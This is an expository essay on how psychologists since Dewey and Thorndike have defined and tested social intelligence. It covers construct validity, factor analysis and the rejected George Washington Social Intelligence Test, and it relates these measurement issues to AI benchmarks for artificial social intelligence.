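# Definitions of social intelligence from Thorndike and Vernon onward, and their use in artificial social intelligence

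## Background: how psychologists define and test an ability

Social intelligence is the ability to understand other people and to act well in dealings with them. AI researchers still quote two old definitions. Edward Thorndike's, from 1920, covers understanding people and acting wisely among them. Philip Vernon's, from 1933, adds, among other things, ease in company and insight into strangers. Psychologists have argued ever since about whether social intelligence is one ability, several, or ordinary intelligence applied to people. Computer scientists have taken up the goal of building artificial social intelligence, which is social intelligence, or part of it, in a machine.

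*The Social Gaze of LLMs* (Liu, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 176 publications on AI systems that interpret human behaviour, quotes both Thorndike and Vernon to explain what social intelligence is. *SocialEval* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) and *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cite Thorndike in the first sentence of their introductions. Both papers present benchmarks (sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers) for language models, which are programs trained to predict the next word of a text.

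An old definition of social intelligence may still be good, but adopting it provides no evidence that a test can measure social intelligence. This section explains the terms from psychological testing needed to determine what AI researchers adopted and whether psychologists had shown that their tests of social intelligence measured anything.

### Understanding people and acting well with them

Liu and colleagues point out that both definitions have a cognitive facet, which is perceiving, remembering, knowing and understanding things about people, and a behavioural facet, which is acting effectively with them.

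A person can understand a social situation and still handle it badly. Suppose Ruth, an engineer, is in a meeting where the manager jokes about a new colleague's accent. She sees at once that the colleague is humiliated, that he is laughing only because everyone else is, and that the manager hasn't noticed. She could explain all of this to a friend that evening. But in the meeting she says loudly, "Don't be upset, he does that to everyone," and makes things much worse. Ruth would still get full marks on a written test about the meeting.

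Acting well also takes a good deal of thinking. Kang, Day and Meara (2005), in *Social and Emotional Intelligence*, break down one social action, changing how another person feels. Someone attempting this has to choose a strategy (such as calming talk), carry it out, watch whether it is working, and switch to another if it isn't. Ruth could have gone wrong at any of these steps. They see the breadth of a definition that includes both facets as part of its appeal, and also as one reason psychologists have found social intelligence so hard to measure.

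### Constructs and operational definitions

Psychologists cannot measure social intelligence directly. They call such a quality a construct, which *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines as an attribute that psychologists postulate in people and assume is reflected in their test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting test scores as measures of the construct.

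Their example is an imaginary test proposed as a measure of proneness to anxiety. High scorers' palms sweat more when they hear that they have failed an exam, which is consistent with a test of anxiety but also with a test of academic ambition. Their fraternity brothers also rate them as tense, and scores on the test rise with scores on an established anxiety scale. Scores are almost unrelated to social class or career aims, which makes the ambition interpretation hard to defend. No single result establishes what the test measures, and the near-zero correlations matter as much as the positive results.

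A verbal definition gives the meaning of a word. An operational definition specifies a procedure whose result stands for the construct, such as counting a person's correct answers to forty questions about photographed faces. The physicist Percy Bridgman held that the procedure is the whole meaning of a term, writing that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations." On this view, length measured by ruler and length measured by the travel time of light are two concepts and, strictly speaking, should have two names. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what an intelligence test measures, which Lancaster University gives as an example of the trouble with operational definitions.

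According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard Bridgman's position as extreme. Hunger shows why a concept cannot always be equated with its measure. An experimenter may measure hunger by hours since the last meal, but Cronbach and Meehl observe that a theorist who means the body's need for food will not accept the two as the same, because an animal that has been running needs more food than one that has been asleep. Bridgman's worry about names is still useful, because two researchers can quote the same sentence from 1920, score people or programs on quite different tasks, and both report a result about "social intelligence".

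### Correlation, factor analysis and g

Most evidence about tests comes as correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores go together. At 1 they rise in perfect step, at 0 a person's score on one test does not help predict their score on the other, and at −1 one falls as the other rises. The square of the correlation is the share of variation the two tests have in common, so tests that correlate at .50 share 25 per cent of their variation and tests that correlate at .10 share 1 per cent.

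People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. A full intelligence battery, according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, typically has 11 to 17 measures covering such things as memory, basic mathematics and spatial reasoning, and the correlations among them come out positive. Factor analysis is a statistical method for explaining such a table of correlations by a few underlying factors. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the basic model as

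x = Lf + e

where x is a person's scores on the tests, f is that person's standing on the factors, L contains the loadings (how strongly each test depends on each factor) and e is error. With a single factor and scores on a common scale, the correlation that the model predicts between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of .8 and .7 should correlate .56.

When applied to a varied battery of tests, the method reliably finds one factor on which every test loads, called general intelligence, or g. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that g typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores, and *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that the g from one varied battery correlates highly with the g from another. Researchers still don't know why scores on the tests correlate. A single mental capacity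 may cause people to do well on all of them, or g may be only a summary of the scores and a consequence of them.

A test of social intelligence can have some positive correlation with ordinary intelligence tests and still measure a distinct ability. Kang and colleagues note that, by some standards, an ability must show such a correlation to count as intelligence at all. But if the correlation is too high, the test seems to be measuring g again, using questions about people instead of numbers.

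The same calculation works on machines, with language models as the test-takers. Kearns describes an analysis in which Ilić and Gignac (2024) took the benchmark scores of 591 models and found one factor that loaded on every benchmark and accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation. It is tempting to call this a machine g. Kearns argues that such factors largely stand in for the size of the model, since bigger models do better at nearly everything, and human test-takers have no comparable design setting. (In Ilić and Gignac's data the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, explained only a quarter of the variation in the factor, so size by that measure can't be all of it.)

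### Convergent and discriminant validity

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argue that a test of a new construct needs both convergent and discriminant validity. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with different measures of the same construct, and it lacks discriminant validity if it correlates too highly with tests of other constructs.

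In an invented example, several hundred adults take two social tests and a vocabulary test. In the first social test, they name the mood of people in photographs, and in the second, they pick the best remark for an awkward situation.

| | Moods in photographs | Best remark | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moods in photographs | 1.00 | | |
| Best remark | .30 | 1.00 | |
| Vocabulary | .55 | .55 | 1.00 |

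The two social tests share 9 per cent of their variation with each other, but each shares about 30 per cent with vocabulary. Ruth's vocabulary would therefore be a better guide to her score on the photographs than her score on the other social test.

It gets worse. Suppose the social tests had nothing in common except whatever the vocabulary test measures. Their correlation should then be the product of their correlations with vocabulary, .55 × .55, which is .3025. The table has .30. The correlation that remains once vocabulary is held constant (the partial correlation) is

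(.30 − .55 × .55) / (1 − .55²) ≈ −.004

or practically zero. There is nothing left over for a shared social ability to explain. If the social tests had correlated .60 with each other and only .25 with vocabulary, the same formula would give .57, and the case for a separate ability would look good.

Random error in the tests would not explain the table, because it lowers all of a test's correlations, including those with vocabulary. A stronger objection draws on Campbell and Fiske's observation that every test score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. Both social tests might use long, difficult answer options, so that the scores mostly reflect reading skill, and better tests might still reveal a social ability. The table is also consistent with narrow skills. About 70 per cent of the variation in each social test is unrelated to vocabulary. Some of that is error, but some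 could be a real skill at reading faces that does not help in choosing remarks.

Campbell and Fiske's remedy is to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and examine all the correlations together. A test of social intelligence was their classic example of a test that failed because it correlated too highly with tests of something else. Fiske (1997), in *The Method in Multitrait-Multimethod (MT-MM)*, still used social intelligence as his example of a construct that seemed reasonable but could not be separated from general intelligence in the data.

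A low correlation between two abilities may also reflect only a difference in how they were measured. Kang and colleagues note that the few early studies to find social and academic intelligence distinct had used questionnaires for social intelligence and tests with right answers for academic intelligence (the kind ordinary intelligence tests measure).

### Tests, questionnaires and ratings by others

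A performance test scores people on how well they do a task. *On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests* (Hendel and Brysbaert, 2026) uses a test of emotional understanding. In one item, people choose from five answers, including relief, to say what Eve probably feels when an irritating neighbour moves away. In self-report, people describe themselves by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "I am good at predicting what someone will do." The third method is to ask others about the person, either teachers and colleagues or trained observers who watch the person in social situations.

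Self-ratings and tests can give different results. Hendel and Brysbaert cite a meta-analysis by Murphy and Lilienfeld, covering 85 studies and 14,327 participants, in which self-ratings correlated only .10 with tests of recognising emotions. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, the correlation was close to zero (−.06) for understanding others' feelings but .31 for sharing them.

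Murphy and Lilienfeld concluded that people are poor judges of their own skill. Hendel and Brysbaert examined the possibility that the performance tests are also partly at fault. They gave 227 adults four tests of recognising or understanding emotions, tests of vocabulary and general knowledge, and questionnaires about matters such as friendships, confidence in company and satisfaction with life. The four emotion tests correlated with one another, which supports their convergent validity. As a group, they also correlated with vocabulary and knowledge, but not with how the participants described their social lives. This casts doubt on treating a high score on such a test as a sign of social skill. But all the social outcomes were self-reported, so the study doesn't show whether high scorers would have handled Ruth's meeting any better.

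Ratings by others come closest to measuring the behavioural facet, but they take a lot of work to collect. A researcher may have to interview several people to assess one, and the results often don't correlate with self-report, according to *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind*. Raters also let their impression of one trait affect their ratings of others. Campbell and Fiske recall that in 1920 Thorndike came across a correlation of .63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices, which he thought unreasonable. Questionnaires take much less work, and *Quantifying social performance* describes self-report as the centre of measurement in this field.

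### Theory of mind, agents and benchmarks

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute to others beliefs, desires and intentions that may differ from one's own, and to predict their behaviour from these. Elena Grigorenko's encyclopedia entry *Intelligence, Social* connects it with research on autism. Theory of mind is only part of the cognitive facet of social intelligence. An agent is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. A socially intelligent agent is one designed to understand social interaction and take part in it.

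Benchmarks raise the same problems as psychological tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve word problems from school mathematics, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. A benchmark is therefore an operational definition, and naming it after a construct is a claim that it measures that construct.

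Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78 per cent of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions concerned phenomena with many competing definitions or no clear one. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

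## 1909 to 1933: the definitions of Thorndike, Moss and Hunt, and Vernon

### Dewey and Lull on moral education

The philosopher John Dewey published a definition of social intelligence in 1909. Robert Sternberg and Avery Siying Li credit him with the first mention in their chapter of Sternberg and Kostić's *Social Intelligence and Nonverbal Communication* (2020). Edward Thorndike often gets the credit for the term, and Kihlstrom and Cantor (2000) wrote in their handbook chapter, *Social Intelligence*, that he coined it in 1920. *Social Intelligence* (2019), a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Intelligence*, credits Thorndike only with popularising the concept.

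In *Moral Principles in Education*, Dewey (1909) defined social intelligence as "the power of observing and comprehending social situations." He wanted schools to develop it along with social power, meaning "trained capacities of control," and social interests, roughly a concern for the common good. In Dewey's view, morality needs all three. His social intelligence has only a cognitive facet, because acting on what one understands belongs to social power.

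Dewey's social situations were also much larger than a conversation or a meeting. He complained that children did sums about banking and brokerage without learning about the business dealings behind them, which he compared to learning to swim out of the water. He wanted history lessons to explain how society works now, and geography lessons to explain how rivers and mountains keep people apart or bring them together. A pupil with social intelligence in this sense would understand what a bank does for a town, but might not be able to tell what the banker was feeling.

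Dewey held that social power needed practice. He observed that forty children who read the same book and recite the same lesson have nothing to tell one another, because everyone already knows the lesson. He preferred work in which each child makes something the others can use.

Herbert Lull also tied the term to moral teaching in the title of *Moral instruction through social intelligence*, published in 1911 and again in Seattle in 1913. The phrase may well predate both works, since Dewey drew freely on one of his earlier essays for the 1909 book.

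Thorndike did not coin the term, but Dewey had used it for something different from what the psychologists meant. Dewey was describing what a school should give all its pupils, while Thorndike was describing an ability that varies from person to person and that an employer might want to find.

### Thorndike's article in *Harper's*

Thorndike, a psychologist at Teachers College in New York, published "Intelligence and Its Uses" in *Harper's Magazine* in 1920. The US Army had given intelligence tests to about 1.7 million men during the First World War, and businesses were becoming interested in using similar methods to choose and place employees. Thorndike wrote the article for general readers and addressed the practical question of what a person's intelligence is good for, and in which job.

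Thorndike argued that nobody is equally intelligent for every sort of problem. For practical purposes, he thought it enough to distinguish three intelligences. Mechanical intelligence is the ability to understand and manage things, such as a boat or a lathe. Abstract intelligence is the ability to understand and manage ideas and symbols, such as words, numbers and scientific laws. Social intelligence is "the ability to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls ..."

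The dash is easy to lose. Weis and Süß (2005), in *Social Intelligence*, a review of how psychologists have tried to measure the construct, quote Thorndike with "and to act wisely" where he had only the dash. They then assign understanding people to the cognitive facet and acting wisely to the behavioural facet, and "manage" drops out of the analysis. With the dash in place, acting wisely is a restatement of understanding and managing people. It isn't a further item on a list. Both facets are already there in the verbs "understand" and "manage", which Thorndike used for lathes and numbers as well. (Kihlstrom and Cantor keep the two verbs together when they summarise his three intelligences.)

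This affects what "wisely" can mean. If acting wisely were a separate requirement, it might exclude people who handle others skilfully for bad ends. If it only restates the first phrase, it may mean little more than "skilfully". But the restatement could also clarify the first phrase, and Thorndike may have added it to show that by managing people he meant something better than manipulating them. We can't tell from the punctuation whether he did, but we nearly can from his examples.

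Thorndike wrote that the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman for lack of social intelligence. Knowing the machines won't help him manage two men who refuse to work side by side. Thorndike used the example to show that a person can have strong mechanical intelligence but weak social intelligence. It is an anecdote, and it doesn't show how often such failures happen or whether good mechanics make worse foremen than other people do.

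His other example is a successful politician, who would probably do well as a salesman or a confidence man (a swindler who first wins his victim's trust). Thorndike thought the ability was general enough that he expected the same person to be good at all three occupations, though they differ a good deal.

The example also implies that social intelligence is morally neutral. A confidence man understands what his victim hopes for and manages him very well. If he has social intelligence, then acting "wisely in human relations" has to include acting effectively for one's own purposes. Dewey had earlier distinguished social intelligence and social power from the social interests that would make them moral. In his terms, the confidence man has the intelligence and the power but lacks the interests.

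The difference may come partly from what Thorndike and Dewey wanted from a science of education. Tomlinson (1997) contrasts Dewey's democratic community of problem solvers with Thorndike's plan for experts and administrators to replace traditional practice with scientifically proven methods. An expert who picks foremen needs to know whether a man can handle a crew, but doesn't have to judge what the crew makes or whether it should be made. A morally neutral definition would suit that job much better than it would suit Dewey's schools.

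Thorndike doubted that psychologists could easily test the ability he had defined. They could show people photographs of faces and ask what emotions they showed, but he didn't think pictures could test most of the ability. Social intelligence is plain to see in nurseries, barracks and salesrooms, he wrote, but "it eludes the formal standardized conditions of the testing laboratory." To show it, a person needs real human beings to respond to, time to adapt the response, and the use of face, voice and gesture.

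These requirements follow from the word "manage". Suppose a foreman tells a tired worker to hurry up, and the worker's jaw sets. The foreman lowers his voice and asks what is causing the delay, and the worker answers. The foreman's second remark should depend on how the worker reacted to the first. A photograph can't react, so it can show at most whether the foreman would have noticed the worker's jaw.

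Ratings by people who know the foreman would avoid this difficulty, but Thorndike had reason to distrust those too, because of what he had found that year in ratings of teachers' voices.

### Moss and Hunt's short definition

Fred Moss and Thelma Hunt, psychologists at George Washington University, reduced the definition to "the ability to get along with others" in their 1927 Scientific American article, *Are You Socially Intelligent?* In it, they analysed 7,000 people's scores on the university's Social Intelligence Test, a written test that other psychologists later rejected.

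Moss and Hunt's definition has only a behavioural facet, which is getting along with people rather than managing them, as in Thorndike's. A foreman who persuades his crew to stay late, even if they complain about him, would rate higher under Thorndike's definition than one who is on excellent terms with everybody but never gets an order out on time. Under Moss and Hunt's definition, the second foreman would rate higher.

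Getting along with others also depends on the others. The manager in Ruth's meeting appeared to get along with everyone in the room, but people may have laughed at his joke only because they were afraid of him. Rank, looks or money can also make a person's relations smooth without any ability on their part. Even a confidence man gets along with his victims, at least until he has taken their money.

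Leaving understanding out of a definition of social intelligence would do little harm if people get along with others because they understand them. Norsworthy (1908), in *The Validity of Judgments of Character*, had already presented it as a fact of everyday life that choosing friends well, selling goods, winning people over to a new opinion and getting on with people in general all depend on the ability to estimate what other people are like. If so, psychologists can measure either understanding or getting along, whichever is easier, and treat it as a guide to the other. Many would have found this convenient, because asking someone to judge a character is much easier than watching them run a factory.

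The assumption is plausible but could be false in two ways. People might judge others well but make no good use of that judgment, as Ruth did when she spoke up in that meeting. Or they might get along well through habits that need little insight, such as being cheerful, punctual and slow to take offence.

### Vernon's list

The British psychologist Philip Vernon included understanding again in his definition of social intelligence in *Some Characteristics of the Good Judge of Personality* (1933). The several parts of his definition are grouped below under the two facets, with invented examples.

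| Part of Vernon's definition | Facet | Someone who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting along with people in general | Behavioural | stays on good terms with neighbours, colleagues and in-laws |
| "Social technique or ease in society" | Behavioural | introduces two guests and leaves them talking happily |
| Knowledge of social matters | Cognitive | knows which questions are rude to ask a new acquaintance |
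| "Susceptibility to stimuli from other members of a group" | Neither neatly | breaks off a story when the others start glancing at the clock |
| Insight into the passing moods of strangers | Cognitive | sees that the clerk behind the counter is upset |
| Insight into strangers' lasting personality traits | Cognitive | guesses after ten minutes that a fellow passenger is stubborn |

Vernon kept Moss and Hunt's idea of getting along with others and added ease in company, but he left out Thorndike's "manage" and "wisely". In the thirteen years after Thorndike's article, the behavioural facet had therefore shifted somewhat from getting people to do things towards being comfortable and welcome among them. For example, a shy foreman whose crew willingly does whatever he asks fits Thorndike's definition well but Vernon's rather less well.

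"Ease in society" is also ambiguous. It can mean the skill of making an occasion go smoothly, or it can mean feeling relaxed in company, as the manager with the joke did. Feeling relaxed is closer to temperament than to ability.

Susceptibility to stimuli from a group is the item that resists sorting. Noticing that people are looking at the clock is perception, and so cognitive. But "susceptibility" suggests being moved by what one notices, which is a reaction, and a reaction may be a good or a bad one. The new colleague at the meeting laughed at a joke about himself because everyone else was laughing. He was highly susceptible to the group, and it did him no good at all. The same quality might make one person tactful and another a follower. Weis and Süß omit this item when they divide Vernon's definition into cognitive and behavioural parts, so their version is tidier than the original.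 (Later authors have reworded both his definition and Thorndike's further.)

Sternberg and Li's chapter quotes two definitions, from 1973 and 1986, that combine understanding people with acting suitably towards them. Weis and Süß are therefore wrong to write that only Thorndike's and Vernon's definitions specify both components.

Vernon's definition doesn't say how to weight or combine the items it lists, so a tester has to decide. If each item counted equally, a woman who reads strangers brilliantly but dreads parties might get the same total as a man who loves parties but can't read anyone. Adding up the items makes sense only if they tend to occur together, which testers can find out only by studying people.

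The list appears on the third page of a sixteen-page article, so it is presumably a summary of what people meant by the term, not a conclusion from Vernon's data, which fit the list rather badly.

### Vernon's 48 judges

Vernon observed that people's judgments of personality from photographs may be very inaccurate on average, although some judges do considerably better than others. He wanted to know what the better judges were like. He used twenty measures to test how well 48 people judged the personalities of themselves, their friends and associates, and strangers. He also measured their intellectual and artistic tendencies and how social or asocial they were.

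If judging people is a single ability, people who score well on one measure of it should tend to score well on the others. Vernon reported "an extreme absence of consistency" among the tests, even though twenty measures allow 190 pairwise comparisons. People's accuracy depended on whom they were judging, what they had to judge about that person, and the conditions.

One possible explanation is that the tests were simply poor. Random error lowers correlations, by an amount that psychologists can calculate:

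observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. Suppose two of the judging tests each had a reliability of .40 and the abilities behind them correlated .50. The expected correlation between the scores would be .50 × .40, or .20. With only 48 people, psychologists would normally accept that a correlation differs from zero only if it reached about .28. A fairly strong connection between judging friends and judging strangers could therefore have gone unnoticed.

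Random error can't easily account for another of Vernon's findings, however. Although the tests disagreed with one another, the good and bad judges had fairly uniform personalities. If the scores had been mostly noise, the high scorers would have been a random selection of the 48 and should have had no particular character. (Some patterns will turn up by chance when a psychologist compares several small groups on several traits, so this is only a partial answer.)

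Good judges of themselves were more intelligent than average and had a stronger sense of humour. Good judges of friends and associates were less intelligent and less socially inclined than good self-judges, but more artistic. Good judges of strangers were distinctly more artistic and more intelligent than average and, under certain conditions, more asocial.

This fits poorly with Vernon's own definition, which includes insight into strangers alongside getting along with people and ease in society. In some conditions in his data, the people with this insight were the least drawn to company. Norsworthy's assumption suggests the opposite. If judging people well makes dealings with them go well, good judges should have more pleasant dealings than most people, and more reason to seek them out.

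There are several possible reasons why they might not. Someone who stands at the edge of a party has more time to watch people than someone busy talking in the middle of it. Or perhaps a person who quickly sees that a stranger is vain or bored enjoys the conversation less. Vernon's results are compatible with either explanation, and with others.

Whatever the reason for them, Vernon's results already suggest that a person can be strong in the cognitive facet and weak in the behavioural one. The evidence is indirect because Vernon measured his judges' social and asocial tendencies, not how well they dealt with people. Someone who prefers to stay at home may still be good at settling a quarrel. A proper comparison of the facets would have required observing the 48 judges with other people, which is the kind of evidence Thorndike had asked for. The result for judges of friends is also weaker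 than it may look, because they were less sociable than the good self-judges but not necessarily less sociable than the average person.

Both the good self-judges and the good judges of strangers were more intelligent than average, so some of the judging tests were related to academic intelligence but hardly to each other. A psychologist hoping to establish a separate social ability would want the tests to be closely related to each other and hardly related to academic intelligence.

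The cognitive facet was not a single ability. According to Vernon's evidence, a test of how well people judge strangers would identify different people as good judges than a test of how well they judge their friends. Vernon's definition covers only insight into strangers, whereas Thorndike's covers understanding people in general, presumably including those a person knows best.

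## 1925 to 1960: the first test and why psychologists rejected it

### The George Washington Social Intelligence Test

In the autumn of 1925, the 1,200 students of George Washington University took a written test of social intelligence. The Harvard Crimson (1925) reported that Fred Moss had already tried the test in several thousand cases when selecting policemen, and now hoped to find out which students were good mixers and would succeed in life. The newspaper was interested in one question, about a Harvard graduate working as caretaker of a small playground. Students had to underline what he most likely was: a drunkard or drug addict, unusually fond of children, unable to adjust to a position of responsibility, or a moron.

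Moss built the test with colleagues in his department. *The Cambridge Handbook of Intelligence* lists him, Thelma Hunt, Katharine Omwake and M. M. Ronning as authors of the 1927 edition. That year Moss and Hunt presented the test to the public in their *Scientific American* article.

Moss (1929) describes each of the original test's six parts in *Applications of Psychology*. According to Weis and Süß, a shorter revised form kept four of them and added a test of humour.

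| Part | Form | What the test-taker does | Sample of the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment in social situations | Both | picks the best of four solutions | an efficient employee complains constantly, which affects the others |
| Names and faces | Both | studies twelve named faces, then picks them out of a larger group | in the original, four minutes' study and twenty-five faces to search |
| Facial expressions | Original | matches twelve pictures to twelve mental states | scorn, coquetry, bashful appeal |
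| Human behaviour | Both | marks generalisations true or false | "We generally like those who bring good news." |
| Social information | Original | marks fifty statements true or false | sport, cars, theatre, etiquette |
| Mental states behind words | Both | says what state of mind prompted a remark | "He has a very ancient and fish-like smell." |
| Sense of humour | Revised | picks the best ending for a joke | |

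The identities of the twelve people in the photographs are matters of fact, but the question about the playground caretaker requires a guess about a stranger. Underlining "unusually fond of children" was a reasonable guess, but a student would get the mark only if Moss had guessed the same way. Weis and Süß object that the scores depend less on socially intelligent behaviour than on understanding what matters in a certain social milieu.

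The remark about the smell comes from *The Tempest*, where a jester finds Caliban lying on the ground, so a student who had read the play had an advantage. A good salesman who could tell at once that a customer was disgusted might still lose the point if he hesitated between "disgust" and "scorn" on the printed list.

All seven parts belong to the cognitive facet, since nobody reacts to what the test-taker does. Edward Thorndike had wanted a test to involve real people and give the test-taker time to adapt to them. The question about the complaining employee comes closest, since one option is to find out why he has that attitude and try to make an adjustment. But ticking that option is easy, and it doesn't show what the test-taker would do if the employee said that nothing was wrong or burst into tears. That response would be at least as informative as the tick.

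Moss did have behaviour in mind when he defined social intelligence as the ability to get along with people, but his next sentence was about the ability to understand them. He also wrote that abstract intelligence knows what to do, whereas "social intelligence knows how to get it done." By that distinction, the question about the employee tests abstract intelligence, because answering it requires only knowing what to do.

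The revision moved the test further from Thorndike's requirements by dropping the facial expressions part, one of the two that relied on pictures. The names and faces part was then the only one suited to someone who was good with people but slow with words.

### Hunt's validation

Moss published median scores of 81 for 984 high-school students, 101 for 4,840 college freshmen, 111 for 1,217 older undergraduates and 113 for 100 college graduates. A test with fifty questions on subjects such as science, literature and etiquette would probably produce this rise even if the groups had the same social ability, though older students may well understand people better, and colleges may select those who do. The figures also fit poorly with Moss's claim that students with high social intelligence rarely get the best grades.

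In *The Measurement of Social Intelligence* (1928), Hunt tried to show that the scores were related to people's lives outside the test. According to Kihlstrom and Cantor's handbook chapter, she found that high scorers tended to have higher-status occupations, students with high scores took part in more extracurricular activities, and supervisors rated high-scoring employees as better at getting along with people.

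The ratings are the most relevant of these because they concern the ability that Moss and Hunt had defined, but they may have the same problem that Edward Thorndike had found in ratings of teachers' voices. Occupation is weaker evidence. People with more academic intelligence also tend to get higher-status jobs, so vocabulary scores would also correlate with occupation. Membership in student societies is weak evidence too, because a person can join several and still get along badly with the other members.

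Hunt also reported that total scores correlated .54 with the George Washington Mental Alertness Test, an early intelligence test from the same university, so the two tests shared 29 per cent of their variation. If mental alertness correlated .50 with occupational status, a social test that predicted status only through what it shared with the alertness test would correlate .54 × .50, or .27, with status. Hunt would then have needed a correlation well above .27 to credit the result to social intelligence. The same reasoning applies to the results for societies and supervisors.

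A correlation of .54 is not enough by itself to reject the test, because Moss expected the three intelligences to correlate positively, though he described the correlations as usually low. The important question was whether the parts of the social test had something in common that they did not share with the alertness test.

### The factor analyses

Robert Thorndike, Edward's son, took up that question in 1936, when he was also at George Washington University. His paper begins with his father's three types of intelligence. (People still mix up the two men. In *History, Her Story*, the psychologist Maureen O'Sullivan credits "R.L. Thorndike's early article" where she seems to mean the father's.) Robert Thorndike calculated the correlations among ten subtests, five from the social test and five from the alertness test, and analysed them for common factors.

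Campbell and Fiske later reprinted the correlations for six of the ten subtests. They chose three pairs, each with a social subtest and an alertness subtest that made similar demands: learning new material, understanding a passage, or knowing what words mean. The table below shows the correlations of the three social subtests, with the alertness subtests in the last three columns.

| | Names and faces | Humour | Mental states | Learning | Comprehension | Vocabulary |
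|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and faces | | .30 | .23 | .31 | .29 | .30 |
| Humour | .30 | | .31 | .31 | .48 | .40 |
| Mental states | .23 | .31 | | .35 | .35 | .47 |

The social subtests correlate on average .28 with one another and .36 with the alertness subtests. Each correlates most highly with its counterpart in the alertness test. Humour correlates with comprehension (.48), and recognising the mental states behind words correlates with vocabulary (.47). The margin for names and faces is trivial (.31 against .30), and Campbell and Fiske didn't count it as evidence of anything specific.

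The three alertness subtests correlate .48 with one another on average, so they do have something in common. A single factor fitted to all fifteen correlations has loadings of about .44 for names and faces, .58 for humour and .56 for mental states. If the three social subtests had only that factor in common, they would correlate .26, .25 and .32 with each other. They actually correlate .30, .23 and .31, which leaves practically nothing for a social ability to explain.

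Robert Thorndike came to much the same conclusion from all ten subtests, because the social subtests loaded highly on the same general factor as the alertness subtests. Herbert Woodrow then included the social test in a much larger battery, reported in *The Common Factors in Fifty-Two Mental Tests* (1939). Analyzing so many tests could separate several kinds of mental ability, so it was more likely to reveal a distinct social factor if one existed. Kihlstrom and Cantor report that Woodrow found no such factor.

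In *An Evaluation of the Attempts to Measure Social Intelligence* (1937), Robert Thorndike and Saul Stein argued that the test depended so heavily on working with words and ideas that differences in academic intelligence obscured any differences in social intelligence. Their objection was to this test, so a better one might still have found the ability.

The test also failed to show convergent validity. According to Weis and Süß, its scores correlated up to .70 with verbal intelligence, but their correlations with other indicators of social intelligence did not suggest that the test and those indicators measured the same thing. The invented vocabulary example in the first section has the same pattern.

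The test outlived the verdict by decades. Its authors published a new manual in 1955, and Landy reports that people were still taking it in the early 1960s. He calls most of the research on social intelligence from 1920 to the early 1960s a "largely mindless empirical search for any correlates" of the test. (He dates the test to 1926, but the Crimson had written about it the previous October.)

English researchers were still giving the test to police officers in 1975, half a century after Moss tested policemen. In *Assessment of the Social Skills of Police Officers*, Cooper and Bradshaw (1975) concluded that recruits and senior officers had more social skill than constables with eight or more years' experience. Given what Robert Thorndike had found, the scores could just as well mean that the experienced constables were less practised at written tests.

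### Wechsler's objection

David Wechsler, who designed the best-known intelligence tests for adults, went further than Thorndike and Stein. In 1958 he wrote that social intelligence is just general intelligence applied to social situations. He allowed that one of his subtests, in which people arrange pictures to tell a story, might measure how well they understand such situations, but he did not see this as a reason to recognise a second kind of intelligence.

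If Wechsler was right, scores on a good test of social intelligence should correlate with general intelligence about as highly as random error in the tests allows. A correlation of .54 is too low for that unless the tests were very unreliable. If each test had a reliability of .85, the correlation without random error would be .54 ÷ .85, or about .64, which leaves some 60 per cent of the variation unshared. The .70 that Weis and Süß mention would become .82, which leaves about a third unshared. A perfect correlation would appear as .54 only if the reliabilities were about .54, and tests that unreliable would be nearly useless for judging an individual student.

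Wechsler's position also implies that different social tests should have nothing in common beyond general intelligence. Robert Thorndike's and Woodrow's data both support this.

These results are consistent with each other if the test measured general intelligence and several narrow skills, such as remembering faces. The general factor accounted for only 19 per cent of the variation in the names-and-faces subtest. This explanation differs slightly from Wechsler's, but it gives equally little support to the idea of a single social intelligence.

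The third consequence of his claim, and the most important for the behavioural facet, is that people with the same general intelligence should handle others equally well, apart from differences in such things as experience or interest. To check this, psychologists would have had to watch people of equal intelligence deal with a complaining employee on several occasions and see whether the same people kept doing better. Hunt's supervisors had seen something like this, but she had only their ratings. The factor analyses contain no data on behaviour, so they can't settle whether Ruth's clumsiness at the meeting came from a lack of intelligence.

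The exception for experience and interest also weakens Wechsler's claim. If "applied" covers whatever makes an intelligent person tactful, including patience, practice and a liking for people, then no result could count against him. He would also have conceded most of what Edward Thorndike wanted, because a factory owner choosing a foreman cares whether the man applies his intelligence to his crew.

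According to Kihlstrom and Cantor, Shanley, Walker and Foley conceded in a 1971 reply that the correlations they had found between social and general intelligence were too weak to support Wechsler's assertion. This seems right, and it applies to the older figures too. A modest correlation between two tests is evidence that they overlap, but Wechsler's assertion requires them to measure nearly the same thing. Weak correlations don't establish a separate social intelligence either, since poor or narrow tests also produce them.

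### Judging other people

By then some psychologists had dropped the behavioural facet from the definition as well as the test. In 1947 Wedeck defined social intelligence as the ability to "judge correctly the feelings, moods, and motivation of individuals" (quoted in Weis and Süß). Ruth, who saw at once that her colleague was humiliated, has plenty of social intelligence by this definition. The definition at least fits a test that people can take at a desk, but the tester has to know which judgments are correct.

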